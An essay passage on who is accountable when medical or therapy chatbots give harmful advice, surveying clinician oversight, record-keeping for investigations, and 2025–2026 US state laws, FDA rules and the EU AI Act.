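A company can take on some of a clinician's responsibilities. It can pay compensation and publish its safety tests, and, unlike an individual doctor, it can correct a fault for every user at once. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) shifts attention from whether the software deserves trust to whether the institutions behind it do. This seems right, because institutions can make commitments and break them.

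An institution can also use a supervisor to avoid blame. If a hospital expects a doctor to approve 200 chatbot replies an hour and she misses a dangerous one, it is unfair to blame her alone, because the hospital chose the workload and the company chose how the chatbot handles uncertain cases. She should be answerable for mistakes she had a realistic chance to catch.

The family may also want to know why it happened. A doctor can explain what she was thinking, apologise and change how she practises. A chatbot can write an explanation, but that explanation may not describe what produced the advice. The company should therefore keep the conversation, the instructions the chatbot received and the exact version of the model, so that investigators can repeat the case and find out what changes the answer.

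### What the rules require

Illinois has one of the strictest laws on AI therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work, and for some other support with safeguards, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law is meant to ensure safety by requiring a licence, so a chatbot cannot legally act as a therapist however well it understands patients. An incompetent chatbot may still be legal if its maker never offers it as therapy.

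Other states have put more weight on disclosure. A 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots to tell users that they are not human. Two California laws took effect in January 2026. One requires the makers of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if the users might otherwise think it was a person, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. The other forbids AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. In 2025, Nevada banned companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care.

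The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software by its intended use and assesses whether it is safe and effective for that use. When the agency's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, it had not authorised any. By law, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and doesn't have to rely primarily on them. This condition comes closer than the state laws to requiring understanding, but it requires it of the professional rather than the software. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients.

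The European Union's AI Act sets both safety and disclosure requirements. It treats many AI medical devices, and systems that triage emergency patients, as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks and design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the Act mentions automation bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, in some cases until August 2028. A separate rule requires chatbots to be recognisable as AI, whether or not they are high-risk.

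Professional bodies mostly want clinicians to stay in charge. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that software should assist doctors. In November 2025 the American Psychological Association advised people not to use chatbots or wellness apps in place of care from a qualified professional, citing a lack of evidence and regulation.

None of these rules requires anyone to show that a chatbot understands. That is sensible, because regulators have no accepted test for understanding but can test for the failures that a lack of it would cause. But rules that depend on a product's stated purpose leave a large gap, because they may not cover the other ways people use it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and a grieving person can confide in a general-purpose chatbot that is not marketed as a therapist.
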